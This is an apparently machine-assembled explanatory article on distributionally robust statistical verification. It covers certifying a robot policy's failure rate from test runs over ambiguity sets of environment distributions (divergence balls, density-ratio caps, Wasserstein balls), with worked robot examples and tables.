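# Distributionally robust statistical verification: certifying a policy over a set of possible environment distributions

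## From a pass rate in one simulator to a worst-case guarantee

Distributionally robust statistical verification uses a finite number of test runs to bound how often an automated system will fail when nobody knows exactly what conditions it will meet in use. Ordinary statistical verification draws test conditions at random from one distribution, counts the failures, and bounds the failure rate under that distribution. The robust version gives a bound that holds for every distribution in a set the tester specifies.

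The method combines two older fields. Statistical model checking, from computer science, samples a system's behaviour when an exhaustive analysis would take too long. Distributionally robust optimization chooses the decision whose worst expected result over a set of probability distributions is best. Many of the examples come from robotics, where engineers train and test robots in simulators before using them in buildings that no simulator reproduces exactly.

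### The robot, the run and the margin

A delivery robot must reach its dock within 60 seconds without touching anyone. Its *policy* is the decision rule, typically a neural network, that turns sensor readings into movements, and it stays fixed after training. A *run* is one attempt from start to finish. The *environment* is everything outside the policy that varies randomly from run to run: the friction of the floor, the robot's starting position, the obstacles in the corridor, and the disturbances along the way. The *specification* is the property that each run either satisfies or violates, here docking in time without touching anyone.

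Researchers often write specifications in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, give an example close to the robot's task: at some point in the next 100 seconds, the distance to the goal falls below 10 feet. The delivery robot needs a second condition for the people around it. With distances in metres and a docking tolerance of 10 cm, its specification reads:

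at some time t ≤ 60, d_dock(t) < 0.10; and at every time t ≤ 60, d_person(t) > 0.

The time limit makes this testable. Without it, a robot still wandering the corridor after an hour would not yet have failed, and no finite run could determine whether it would. *Statistical Model Checking* (Legay and Delahaye, 2010) restricts the basic form of the method to such bounded properties for the same reason.

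A verdict of pass or fail discards the near misses. The *margin* keeps them: it is a real number that measures how far a run is from violating the specification, positive when the run satisfies it. For a specification made of two conditions, the margin is the smaller of the two individual scores:

margin = min { the largest value of 0.10 − d_dock(t), the smallest value of d_person(t) }, both over t ≤ 60.

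Suppose the robot stops 2 cm from the centre of its dock and never comes closer than 30 cm to a pedestrian. The scores are 0.08 and 0.30, so the margin is 0.08. Passing a pedestrian at 3 cm would have reduced the margin to 0.03, and stalling 40 cm short of the dock would have reduced it to −0.30. Corso and colleagues, who use the standard name "robustness" for this score, caution that quantities on different scales can distort it. Here the docking score can never exceed 0.10, so keeping five metres from every pedestrian instead of half a metre does not raise the margin. The choice of units and tolerances is part of the specification, and it matters later because the bounds for some ambiguity sets depend on the margins.

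### What 299 clean runs prove

The simulator draws each environment from one probability distribution, the *nominal distribution*, written P₀. Someone chose it, perhaps without much thought, by setting ranges for friction and rules for placing obstacles. The robot has completed 299 simulated runs without a failure, each in a freshly drawn environment.

Each run amounts to the toss of a biased coin. Let p be the probability that a run in an environment drawn from P₀ violates the specification. If the runs are independent, all N of them pass with probability (1 − p)^N. A robot that failed exactly 1% of the time would get through 299 runs unscathed with probability 0.99^299, a little under 5%. A worse robot would do so even more rarely. To turn this into a general bound, pick a small number β, the tolerated chance of being misled, and solve (1 − p)^N = β for p. Any failure probability above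 the solution makes a clean record less likely than β. So, with confidence 1 − β,

p ≤ 1 − β^(1/N).

For N = 299 and β = 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.997%. With 298 runs it is slightly more than 1%, which is why the number 299 appears so often. Fifty-nine clean runs give 5% at the same confidence. The number of runs needed grows in inverse proportion to the target, and *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists 2,995 runs for a bound of 0.1%. The paper also shows that Hoeffding's inequality, a cruder general-purpose bound that ignores how little a rare event varies, needs 15,178 runs before it gives any usable threshold at the 1% level.

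Some runs may fail, and the same reasoning still works. If k of the N runs violate the specification, the bound is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have probability exactly β:

Σ C(N, i) · p^i · (1 − p)^(N − i) = β, summing over i from 0 to k,

where C(N, i) counts the ways to choose which i runs fail. Statisticians know this as the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound, and Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means*, name the Clopper–Pearson interval among the field's usual tools for probabilities. Setting k = 0 gives back the formula above. At 95% confidence the numbers for the delivery robot are as follows.

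| Failed runs | Bound from 299 runs | Runs needed for a 1% bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00% | 299 |
| 1 | 1.58% | 473 |
| 2 | 2.09% | 628 |

One failure in 299 runs therefore doesn't rule out a certificate, but the tester must either accept a weaker bound or do 174 more runs. The number of runs has to be chosen beforehand, however, because stopping as soon as the results look good raises the chance of error.

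Repairing the policy after a failure also resets the count, because the earlier runs tested a different policy. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026) builds this cycle of testing and repair into training. Its procedure trains a controller for a cart-mounted pole or a quadrotor, samples new scenarios, adds any that violate the constraints to the training set and begins again. When a round of sampling finds no violation, the procedure issues the ordinary certificate that, with a stated confidence, a scenario drawn from the scenario distribution has at most a stated probability of violating the constraints or missing a promised level of performance. In general, anyone who repeats a test until the policy passes has to divide β among the attempts. Otherwise, in ten attempts at 95% confidence, each on a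 policy slightly too poor to deserve its certificate, at least one would pass by luck about 40% of the time.

### What more simulation cannot fix

Every probability in that derivation refers to P₀. The robot will work under another distribution, the *deployment distribution*, which nobody has written down. The robot's record in service can therefore differ from the 299 test results for two reasons. *Sampling error* is the gap between the finite test data and the distribution that produced them, and it shrinks with more runs. *Shift* is the gap between the nominal distribution, P₀, and the deployment distribution. A further million clean runs would lower the bound from 1% to about three failures in a million, but the bound would still apply only to the simulator.

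Suppose the robot always skids and fails on a wet floor and never fails on a dry one, and the simulator makes the floor wet in one run out of a thousand. The chance of 299 clean runs is then 74%, so the robot will probably get the 1% certificate, which is correct for the simulator. But in the hospital that buys the robot, cleaners mop often enough that the floor is wet in one run out of ten, so the robot fails 10% of the time. A million more simulated runs would include about a thousand wet floors and estimate the nominal failure probability, 0.1%, quite precisely, but they would give no information about how often the hospital mops.

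Measured shifts can be that large. In *SO-101 Bench*, Hickok (2026) built a simulated copy of a low-cost tabletop robot arm and ran five control policies on the same 45 arrangements of objects, once in the simulator and once on the physical arm. All five succeeded more often in simulation, by 9 to 31 percentage points. Of the 225 pairs of runs, 57 succeeded in simulation and failed on the physical arm, while 10 did the reverse. On one task, dropping a single object into a bin, one policy succeeded in all nine simulated trials but only three of the nine real ones. Nine trials is a small sample, but Hickok attributes the low real scores on the bin tasks largely to the real plastic bin being much lighter than the simulated one, so the arm knocked it out of place. The simulator had this property of the environment wrong in every run, so testing more arrangements of objects would not have corrected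 the error.

The simulator did rank the five systems in the same order as the physical arm. That helps someone choosing between policies, but a certificate concerns the failure rate itself. Hickok suggests reading simulated success rates as an upper limit on real ones. An upper limit on success would not give the upper limit on failure that a certificate needs, and the suggestion is unsafe as a general rule. In *SimFoundry* (2026), a comparison of several policies on other tasks, one policy stacked dishware successfully in 100% of real trials and 34% of simulated ones. A simulator can err in either direction, so no fixed correction will work.

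*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing et al., 2025) distinguishes the reality gap from the performance gap. The reality gap is the difference between the simulated world and the real one, for example in friction, contact, battery voltage and human behaviour. The performance gap is the difference in how well a given policy does in each. A policy that copes with slippery floors may show a small performance gap despite a large reality gap. A robust certificate starts from an assumed limit on the reality gap and derives a limit on the policy's failures. The assumed limit has to come from somewhere other than simulation. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder et al., 2025) argues that simulation results alone cannot support rigorous inference about real performance, and pairs a small number of real trials with simulated copies to estimate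 the simulator's bias.

### The robust certificate

Dutta, Caprio and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Statistical Verification with Imprecise Neural Networks*, observe that existing statistical guarantees refer to a single fixed distribution, often without mentioning it. The robust certificate replaces that distribution with an *ambiguity set*, written U: the set of environment distributions for which the bound has to hold. For any distribution Q, let p(Q) be the probability that a run in an environment drawn from Q violates the specification. The *worst-case failure probability* is the largest value of p(Q) over all Q in U (strictly the supremum, since no single member need attain it). A *certificate* at level δ and confidence 1 − β is then the statement:

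with probability at least 1 − β over the draw of the test data, p(Q) ≤ δ for every Q in U.

U usually contains all distributions within some distance, called the *radius*, of a central distribution. The radius may limit how much more likely each environment becomes or how far environments move; other sets constrain means and variances instead. *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties* (2026) uses a typical definition: it puts the nominal distribution at the centre and assumes that the true distribution lies inside U. If the radius is zero, U contains only P₀ and the result is the ordinary certificate. If U allows any environment to become up to ten times as likely as under P₀, the robot's 1% rises to 10%, at the same 95% confidence.

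The definition contains two probabilities. The first, δ, limits future failures. In the long run, at most a fraction δ of runs under Q will fail. The second, β, concerns the test that has already taken place. Budde and colleagues explain that if many teams each carried out the whole procedure with fresh data, on average up to a fraction β of them would get an incorrect bound. A team cannot tell from its own data whether its bound is incorrect. Under this method, the robot's failure probability is a fixed unknown number and the randomness comes from the draw of the tests, so 95% confidence does not mean that this robot has a 95% chance of being safe.

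Some guarantees combine the two probabilities into one. If 299 tested runs and one future run are all drawn from P₀, each of the 300 is equally likely to have the lowest margin, so the future run's margin falls below all the others with probability at most 1/300, about 0.33%. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 1%, because it averages over all possible test sets, including misleading ones. Long and colleagues call this a marginal guarantee and show that coverage can be good on average but poor for a substantial fraction of test sets. Such guarantees are common in conformal prediction, a family of methods that sets thresholds from ranked scores, so a reader comparing two certificates should check which kind of guarantee each one gives.

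The order of "with confidence" and "for every" can matter too. Suppose a tester simulates 299 clean runs for each of twenty hospitals, each with its own known mix of floors and corridors, and obtains twenty bounds of 1%, each at 95% confidence. For each hospital, the procedure is right at least 95% of the time, but the chance that it is right about all twenty may be as low as 0.95^20, or 36%. The robust certificate puts "for every" inside the confidence statement, so a single draw of the data has to make the bound correct for the whole set. The two orders agree when the ambiguity set is fixed and one common number δ is computed from nominal data, because a number that exceeds the largest failure probability in the set exceeds all of them. They differ when each distribution gets its own bound, as with the hospitals, or when the set itself depends on the data.

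That last case arises from the choice of centre. A tester can centre U on the nominal distribution, so that the radius has to cover only the shift, and account for sampling error separately, for example with the binomial bound. *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (2024) does this, using the simulator's distribution as the centre. A tester can instead centre U on the observed sample, the distribution that gives each of the N observed results a weight of 1/N. Long and colleagues analyse that version for scores such as the margin. They choose the radius so that, with probability at least 1 − β, the set contains the distribution that generated the data. Once the radius is set, their bound holds for every distribution in the set, whatever the sample. The confidence level applies to whether the set contains the distribution that generated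 the data.

A sample-centred set of this kind can shrink as N grows, because its radius accounts for sampling error. It then covers P₀ but may well miss the deployment distribution. To cover both, the radius needs a second term for distribution shift, which stays the same as the tester adds runs. "Distributionally robust" can refer to either kind of set, so the term alone does not show that a guarantee still holds when the policy moves from the simulator to the building.

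Whichever centre the tester picks, the guarantee applies to the deployed robot only if the deployment distribution belongs to U. Outside that set, the certificate gives no bound. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) uses one distribution to describe a robot in a high-fidelity simulator and another to describe a real robot in a laboratory, and its guarantee is valid only under this condition. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) also assumes a known limit on the shift, and points out that robust control theory has long relied on similar assumptions.

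### Randomised training, proofs and searches for failure

Robot builders often say that they have made a policy robust by training it across many simulators. This technique, domain randomization, varies friction, mass, lighting, delays and other conditions during training so that the policy learns to cope with them. Aljalbout and colleagues credit it with successes in drone racing, four-legged walking and dexterous manipulation. It often improves the policy, but it produces no bound on failures. Testing the finished policy across the same randomized simulators does produce a bound, but this is again an ordinary certificate, because choosing a simulator at random and then choosing conditions at random still amounts to sampling from one distribution. Wider randomization during testing only changes that distribution, P₀. If a tester draws one of ten floor types with equal probability, and the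 robot always fails on one type and always passes on the others, the pass rate is 90%. In a building that has only the floor type on which the robot fails, the pass rate is zero. A robust certificate has to account for that building if U includes it.

The other extreme is a guarantee for every single environment. Corso and colleagues reserve the term formal verification for a proof that a system is safe against all disturbances, and note that such proofs scale poorly because they consider every possible execution. A robust certificate is much weaker, because the robot can fail every time in certain environments, provided that no distribution in U gives those environments a total probability above δ. The two guarantees coincide only if U is so large that it includes distributions concentrated on one environment each. Then one failing environment raises the worst-case failure probability to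 1, and the certificate is worthless unless the robot never fails in any environment. A useful ambiguity set therefore has to exclude some distributions.

Engineers also search for failures directly, which is called falsification. An optimizer or a learned adversary steers the simulator towards an environment in which the robot breaks its specification, often by driving the margin down. This is an excellent way to find faults before deployment, but it has two defects as a basis for a failure rate. First, *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that falsification methods tend to converge on a single failure, such as the most likely or the most severe, and leave the rest unexplored. Second, the search picks its environments on purpose, so its results are not draws from P₀ and cannot count towards the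 299. A search that finds no failure therefore yields no value of δ. Finding a failure need not contradict a certificate of 1% either, because the certificate permits rare failures. Falsification can still help engineers choose U. If the robot fails on a wet floor, for example, they have a good reason to make sure that U contains distributions with more wet floors.

### Randomness inside a run

So far we have assumed that each environment determines whether the policy passes. In practice, the policy can pass on one run and fail on the next with the same floor, starting position and obstacles, because sensors are noisy and pedestrians hesitate. The ordinary certificate still holds unchanged, since each run is an independent trial with the same probability of passing, averaged over everything random. For the robust certificate, we have to decide which of these sources of randomness to include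 in the description of the environment, because U can only vary the quantities in that description.

One option is to treat all the randomness as part of the environment. Curcio and colleagues define a scenario as a starting state together with the whole sequence of disturbances during the run. Because their controller and system model are deterministic, the scenario determines the outcome. The ambiguity set can then cover changes in the noise as well as changes in the floor. However, the environment takes much more to describe. A robot that makes ten decisions a second for 60 seconds meets 600 disturbances per run, and the tester has to say which distributions over such sequences are plausible.

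The other option is to leave the inner randomness out of the ambiguity set. If h(x) is the probability that a run in environment x fails, averaged over the randomness within the run, then p(Q) is the average of h(x) over environments x drawn from Q. Distributions in the ambiguity set differ in how often each x occurs, but h stays as it was in the simulator. Dutta and colleagues write their guarantee in this form, averaging a conditional probability of adequate performance over starting states, but they also require it to hold for all the conditional probabilities in their family.

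Keeping h fixed is an assumption, and how safe it is depends on where the randomness comes from. If the policy itself makes random choices, the assumption is fairly safe, because the same software will make them in the same way after deployment. Simulated pedestrians, however, may react differently from real ones. Aljalbout and colleagues describe simulated humans as simplified agents with predefined motion patterns and basic reactions to the robot. Suppose that simulated pedestrians step aside 99 times in 100 and hospital visitors 90 times in 100. The failure probability then rises in every corridor, and no change in the frequencies of floors, obstacles and starting positions can represent that rise. The tester must either include the pedestrians' reactions in the environment or justify the claim that they will not change.

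Neither option covers a pedestrian who might do anything, with no probabilities assigned to the possible actions. Legay and Delahaye warn that statistical model checking cannot handle systems that mix random events with this kind of choice. The simulator needs some way to choose the pedestrian's actions, and the pass rate depends on which way it uses.

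## Sets made by reweighting the simulator's environments

Wet floors are a hundred times as common in the hospital as in the simulator. A reweighting set covers shifts of this kind, in which the deployment distribution Q contains the same environments as the nominal distribution P₀ but in different proportions. The *density ratio* L(x) is the density of environment x under Q divided by its density under P₀. In the hospital, L is 100 for wet floors and about 0.9 for dry ones.

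Reweighting alone can break an ordinary guarantee. In *Robust Validation*, Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020) built prediction intervals meant to contain 95% of outcomes on nine regression data sets. They then reweighted the test data along the direction in which the inputs varied most. Even mild reweighting often pushed coverage below 95%, sometimes far below.

### Five limits on the density ratio

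Three of the standard sets are built the same way, from a convex function φ with φ(1) = 0. The average of φ(L(x)) over environments x drawn from P₀ is a *φ-divergence* (many papers write f for φ), written D(Q‖P₀). It is zero when Q equals P₀, and the ball of radius ρ contains every Q with D(Q‖P₀) ≤ ρ. The review *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) gives the usual choices of φ.

Total variation uses φ(s) = ½|s − 1| and equals the largest difference between an event's probabilities under Q and P₀. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence uses φ(s) = s log s − s + 1, with natural logarithms, and equals the average of log L(x) over environments drawn from Q. The chi-square divergence uses φ(s) = (s − 1)² and equals the variance of the density ratio under P₀.

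A *contamination set* contains all mixtures Q = (1 − ρ)P₀ + ρH, where H can be any distribution. With ρ = 0.02, the robot meets the simulator's conditions 98% of the time and could meet anything in the other 2%. The contamination set lies inside the total variation ball of radius ρ around P₀. The idea comes from Peter Huber's work in robust statistics, and Dutta and colleagues use neural networks to build a family of this kind.

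The last set directly caps the density ratio L(x) at 1/α for every x, with α between 0 and 1. This amounts to assuming that the deployment conditions make up a share α of the simulator's mix. A cap of ten covers any building whose conditions could form a tenth of what the simulator generates. When the centre is a sample of n observations, the cap limits the weight of each observation to 1/(αn). *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2026) uses the cap in this form.

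### Why one number is enough

Verifying a pass/fail specification doesn't require a search over all distributions on the environment space. Such a search looks intractable when an environment includes every disturbance during a run, because the space can then have thousands of dimensions.

Let F be the set of environments in which the policy fails. Write p for the probability of F under P₀ and q for its probability under Q, with p strictly between 0 and 1. Averaged over the failing environments, weighted as in P₀, the density ratio is q/p. Averaged over the passing ones, it is (1 − q)/(1 − p). Because φ is convex, the average of φ(L) over each group is at least φ of the average ratio (Jensen's inequality). Adding the two groups gives

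D(Q‖P₀) ≥ p · φ(q/p) + (1 − p) · φ((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

The right-hand side is the divergence between two biased coins, one landing on "fail" with probability q and the other with probability p. *Minimax Quantile Bounds via Information Measures* (2026) calls this the binary divergence, and we write it as d(q‖p). So every distribution in the ball has a failure probability q for which d(q‖p) is at most ρ.

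Every q that satisfies d(q‖p) ≤ ρ is also achievable. Multiply the probability of each failing environment by q/p and that of each passing environment by (1 − q)/(1 − p). The density ratio is then constant within each group, the inequality becomes an equality, and the new distribution lies in the ball. Therefore

worst-case failure probability = the largest q with d(q‖p) ≤ ρ.

Cauchois and colleagues derive the same result from the data-processing inequality, the rule that summarising data cannot increase a divergence. Jiang and Guan (2013), in *Data-driven Chance Constrained Stochastic Program*, use Lagrangian duality and state the result the other way round. They show that requiring failures to stay below some level throughout the ball is equivalent to imposing a stricter limit under P₀ alone.

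The tester therefore doesn't need to know anything about the shape of F or the dimension of the environment. But the certificate no longer accounts for near misses. A robot that fails in 1% of runs and passes pedestrians at 1 cm in the rest gets the same certificate as one that fails in 1% and stays a metre away in the rest.

When runs include randomness that the ambiguity set doesn't cover, the formula still gives a valid upper bound, but the bound may not be attainable. Suppose the set covers floors and obstacles, while sensor noise keeps its simulated distribution. The bound remains valid because, as *Finite-Sample Binary Hypothesis Testing via Rényi Divergences* (2026) notes, adding the same independent random variable to both distributions leaves the divergence unchanged. However, a policy that fails 1% of the time in every environment, purely because of sensor noise, will fail 1% of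 the time under any reweighting of the environments, while the total variation formula with ρ = 0.02 gives 3%.

### The formulas at a nominal failure probability of 1%

For total variation, d(q‖p) is |q − p|, so the worst case is p + ρ. For chi-square it is (q − p)²/(p(1 − p)), and solving for q gives p + √(ρp(1 − p)). The KL version has no closed form. The worst case is the largest q satisfying

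q · log(q/p) + (1 − q) · log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ ρ,

which a computer finds by repeated halving of an interval. In a contamination set, the worst H puts all its weight on failing environments, giving (1 − ρ)p + ρ. With a capped density ratio, the worst Q makes every failing environment 1/α times as likely, giving p/α. Any result above 1 means 1.

The table uses ρ = 0.02 for the first four sets and a cap of ten for the last. Its final column inverts the formula to give the highest nominal failure probability that allows a 1% certificate.

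| Set | Worst case | At p = 1% | At p = one in a million | Largest p for a 1% certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | p + ρ | 3.00% | 2.0001% | none |
| Contamination | (1 − ρ)p + ρ | 2.98% | 2.0001% | none |
| KL | largest q with KL(q‖p) ≤ ρ | 3.6% | 0.29% | 0.053% |
| Chi-square | p + √(ρp(1 − p)) | 2.4% | 0.014% | 0.27% |
| Density ratio | p/α | 10% | 0.001% | 0.10% |

With total variation or contamination at this radius, even a policy that never fails in simulation cannot earn a 1% certificate, because the set allows 2% of deployment to consist of failures. With the other three sets, a policy can earn the certificate if its p is low enough, but showing this takes many more than 299 clean runs.

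A radius of 0.02 allows a different amount of shift under each distance, so the 1% column doesn't show that chi-square is the least pessimistic choice. For a fairer comparison, suppose the hospital differs from the simulator only in how often the floor is wet, which is one run in ten instead of one in a thousand. For a policy whose nominal failure probability is 1%, the next table shows the smallest radius at which each set includes the hospital and the policy's worst-case failure probability at that radius.

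| Set | Smallest radius that includes the hospital | Worst case at p = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.099 | 10.9% |
| Contamination | 0.099 | 10.8% |
| KL | 0.37 | 18% |
| Chi-square | 9.8 | 32% |
| Density ratio | cap of 100 | 100% |

None of the four sets with radius 0.02 includes the hospital. At radii large enough to include it, chi-square gives a worse bound than KL or total variation, and the density-ratio cap gives no information. The chi-square bound is worse because the divergence squares the density ratio, so a hundredfold increase in the probability of one rare condition makes the distance very large. A chi-square ball large enough to allow that increase also includes many other distributions, some much worse for the policy.

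Definitions of the divergences also vary between papers, so a certificate has to include the divergence's formula along with the radius. Cauchois and colleagues and *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data* put a factor of ½ in the chi-square divergence, which changes the formula to p + √(2ρp(1 − p)) and raises the 2.4% to 3.0%. Jiang and Guan leave the ½ out of total variation, which lowers the 3% to 2%. Swapping Q and P₀ in the KL divergence raises the 3.6% to 4.4%.

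### What happens to very rare failures

Suppose engineers improve the robot until its failure rate in simulation drops from 1% to one in a million, a factor of 10,000. The KL certificate drops only from 3.6% to 0.29%, a factor of about 12. The ball of radius 0.02 contains a distribution under which failures are almost 2,900 times as common as in the simulator.

That distribution has a small KL divergence because the divergence averages the *logarithm* of the density ratio over Q. The logarithm of 2,900 is about 8, and only 0.29% of the environments under Q have that ratio, so they contribute about 0.023. The passing environments are each slightly less likely than before, which lowers the total to 0.020.

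Whether an increase of this size is plausible depends on why the robot fails. If all its failures come from one condition, such as a wet floor, that the simulator generates once in a million runs, a building where that condition occurs in 0.29% of runs is believable. If the failures come from dozens of unrelated coincidences, all of them would have to be thousands of times more common in the same building, and the KL bound is probably far too high.

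Birrell, Dupuis and colleagues (2019), in *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events*, trace the problem to what the KL ball leaves uncontrolled. It limits the mean of the log density ratio, whereas bounds on rare events need control over all its moments. They use Rényi divergences instead, which for an order a > 1 they define as

R_a(Q‖P₀) = log(average of L(x)^a over P₀) / (a(a − 1)).

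An inequality that goes back to *Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Renyi divergence* (2013) then gives, for the failure probability q under Q,

q ≤ p^(1 − 1/a) · exp((a − 1) · R_a).

The exponent of p determines how much a very low nominal failure probability tightens the bound. As a approaches 1, the Rényi divergence becomes the KL divergence and the exponent falls to zero. At a = 2, the divergence is a function of the chi-square divergence and the bound is proportional to √p. As a goes to infinity, the constraint becomes a cap on the density ratio and the bound becomes proportional to p. With a = 10 and R_a ≤ 0.02, a nominal failure probability of one in a million rises to at most about five in a million. This bound is much tighter than 0.29%, but it requires a stronger assumption, because the tester has to justify a limit on the tenth power of the density ratio.

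Even the √p behaviour of chi-square can be too weak. Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence*, studied how fast a rare event's probability changes, in relative terms, with a model parameter. The standard variance-based bound on that sensitivity grows like 1/√p as the event becomes rarer, and they call the bound "rather useless" because the sensitivity itself should stay moderate.

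A cap on the density ratio avoids the amplification because it multiplies every failure probability by the same factor. Birrell and colleagues doubt that testers can often justify a cap. In their model of battery lifetimes, fitted to 124 observed failures, a cap excludes every alternative in which the probability of very early failure falls off more slowly than in the fitted model. The same problem arises if a robot simulator draws walking speeds from a bell curve and real speeds have a heavier tail. The density ratio then grows without limit at high speeds, so no finite cap is large enough.

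### Environments with zero nominal probability

The main objection to KL and chi-square balls is that they exclude every distribution that gives positive probability to an environment with zero probability under P₀. For both divergences, φ(s) grows faster than s, so moving any probability to such an environment makes the divergence infinite. A cap on the density ratio also excludes these distributions, because any multiple of zero is zero. Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2018), in *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls*, consider this a serious drawback when data are few or the environment has many dimensions, since a sample will then miss most of the values that could occur.

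The drawback is most obvious when the tester centres the ball on the test runs. After 299 clean runs, the observed failure probability is zero. The chi-square formula gives 0 + √(ρ · 0 · 1) = 0, the density-ratio formula gives 0/α = 0, and the KL ball contains only distributions over the 299 environments that the robot has passed. The worst-case failure probability is therefore zero at every radius, and it would also be zero after three clean runs. Total variation and contamination sets still give ρ if they may include untested environments. According to *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, most papers on total variation exclude such environments, and that version also gives zero.

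Swapping the arguments of the KL divergence avoids this problem. The reversed ball contains the distributions under which the observed data would be sufficiently likely, including those that give probability to environments missing from the sample. If the sample contains no failures, the worst-case failure probability over the ball is 1 − exp(−ρ). Setting ρ = log(1/β)/N gives 1 − β^(1/N), which is the ordinary bound for N runs without a failure. A reversed ball of that radius therefore accounts for sampling error but not for distribution shift.

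The simplest fix works for every set in the first table and handles the two sources of error separately. The binomial bound first limits p under the nominal distribution, where 299 clean runs give p ≤ 1% with 95% confidence. That 1% then goes into the worst-case formula. Each formula increases with p, so whenever the bound on p is correct, the inflated bound is correct for every distribution in the set at once, and the confidence level stays at 95%. The sets are now centred on P₀ instead of the sample, and the robot's 299 runs support certificates of 3%, 2.98%, 3.6% or 2.4%, depending on the set.

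Cauchois and colleagues instead combine the steps by ranking scores. For a new run from any distribution in the KL ball of radius 0.02, their theorem raises the marginal guarantee from 1 in 300 to about 2.0%. This is still a marginal guarantee, so it is not directly comparable to the 3.6%.

Neither method helps with environments that the simulator never generates. If the simulator has no glass doors, a KL, chi-square or density-ratio certificate does not cover a building that has them, however many runs the tester adds and however large the radius. The lighter bin in Hickok's real trials was such a shift, because its true weight had zero probability under the nominal distribution. Total variation and contamination sets do include distributions with glass doors, but their certificates count all unfamiliar environments as failures, up to a total probability of ρ.

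A tester can also broaden P₀. Jiang and Guan suggest smoothing the estimated distribution, for example by replacing each observation with a small bell curve, so that every value has positive probability. The test runs must then come from the broadened distribution. Smoothing works for quantities the simulator already represents, such as friction or the weight of a bin, but it cannot add a glass door to a simulator in which every door is opaque.

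Smoothing also addresses only a symptom of a more basic problem, which is that none of these sets accounts for how similar two environments are. Suppose every simulated floor has a friction coefficient of exactly 0.50 and every hospital floor has 0.49. The total variation distance between the two distributions is 1, the largest possible value, and the KL divergence is infinite. Both values would be the same if the hospital's floors were sheet ice, even though a change to 0.49 would barely affect the robot and ice might make it fail every run.

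## Wasserstein balls: environments may move a limited distance

A Wasserstein ball limits how far environments move, so it counts a change in friction from 0.50 to 0.49 as small and a change from 0.50 to sheet ice as large. Think of probability as sand heaped over the possible environments. Turning the nominal distribution P₀ into another distribution Q means carrying sand from some environments to others, and moving a share of the heap costs that share multiplied by the distance. The *type-1 Wasserstein distance* is the cost of the cheapest way to do it:

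W(P₀, Q) = the smallest possible average of d(X, Y), over all ways of pairing X drawn from P₀ with Y drawn from Q.

Here d(x, y) is the distance between environments x and y, and the tester has to choose this distance function. The ambiguity set of radius θ contains every Q with W(P₀, Q) ≤ θ. Chen and colleagues describe θ as a transport budget.

Suppose for now that only friction varies and that d is the difference between two friction coefficients. Changing every floor from 0.50 to 0.49 gives a Wasserstein distance of 0.01. Turning every floor to ice, with a coefficient of 0.05, gives a distance of 0.45, but turning one floor in ten to ice gives only 0.045. A ball of radius 0.05 therefore contains a building where every floor is slightly more slippery and a building where one floor in ten is icy, but not a building where every floor is icy.

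None of these environments needs to have positive probability under P₀. A Wasserstein ball can therefore include the lighter bin in Hickok's real trials, which no KL, chi-square or density-ratio ball could. If every real bin weighed 0.2 kg less than the simulated one and d measured the difference in weight in kilograms, the two distributions would be 0.2 apart. A ball centred on a sample can likewise include environments outside the sample. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, note that a Wasserstein ball around a sample contains continuous distributions as well as discrete ones, whereas a KL ball does not.

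Divergences can also rate a small shift as larger than a big one. Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, slightly reduced the contrast of a photograph and treated the grey levels of the faded copy as the nominal distribution. The KL divergence was 5.05 to the original photograph but only 2.33 to a version too dark to make out. Any KL ball large enough to include the original therefore included the dark version too. By Wasserstein distance, the original was closer, at 30.7 compared with 84.0 for the dark version.

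The ball still contains only environments that the description can express. If the description has no entry for how transparent a door is, glass doors stay outside the set. The tester can include them by adding the entry, but then has to decide how far a glass door is from an opaque one.

### The worst case moves the nearest environments first

Let dist(x) be the distance from environment x to the nearest environment in which the policy fails, which is zero if the policy already fails in x. A margin of exactly zero counts as a failure here. When a ball of radius θ is centred on N sampled environments, each carries probability 1/N, so whole environments can move a total distance of at most θN. Moving any passing environment into the failure region raises the failure probability by 1/N, so the most damaging distribution moves those with the smallest dist(x) first. Chen and colleagues state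 this as a theorem, which they credit to Gao and Kleywegt and to Blanchet and Murthy's *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport* (2016).

Take ten sampled environments, one of which already fails, and a radius of θ = 0.05. The budget is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5.

| Environment | Distance to failure | Budget spent | Share that now fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | all |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | all |
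| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | all |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | half |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0 | none |
| 6 to 10 | more than 0.5 | 0 | none |

After the third environment only 0.2 of the budget remains, which is enough to move half the weight of the fourth. The failure probability rises from 10% to 3.5/10, or 35%, which is the highest for any distribution in the ball.

Chen and colleagues also do the reverse calculation, finding the largest radius θ for a chosen bound δ on the failure probability. The bound holds throughout the ball exactly when the δN smallest distances add up to at least θN. The two smallest distances in the table add up to 0.1, so for these ten environments a bound of 20% holds only for radii up to 0.01. A bound of 40% holds for radii up to 0.07.

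Unlike a divergence ball, a Wasserstein ball accounts for near misses. Doubling the distances in the table would lower the worst case from 35% to 27.5%, even though the policy would still fail in one in ten sampled environments.

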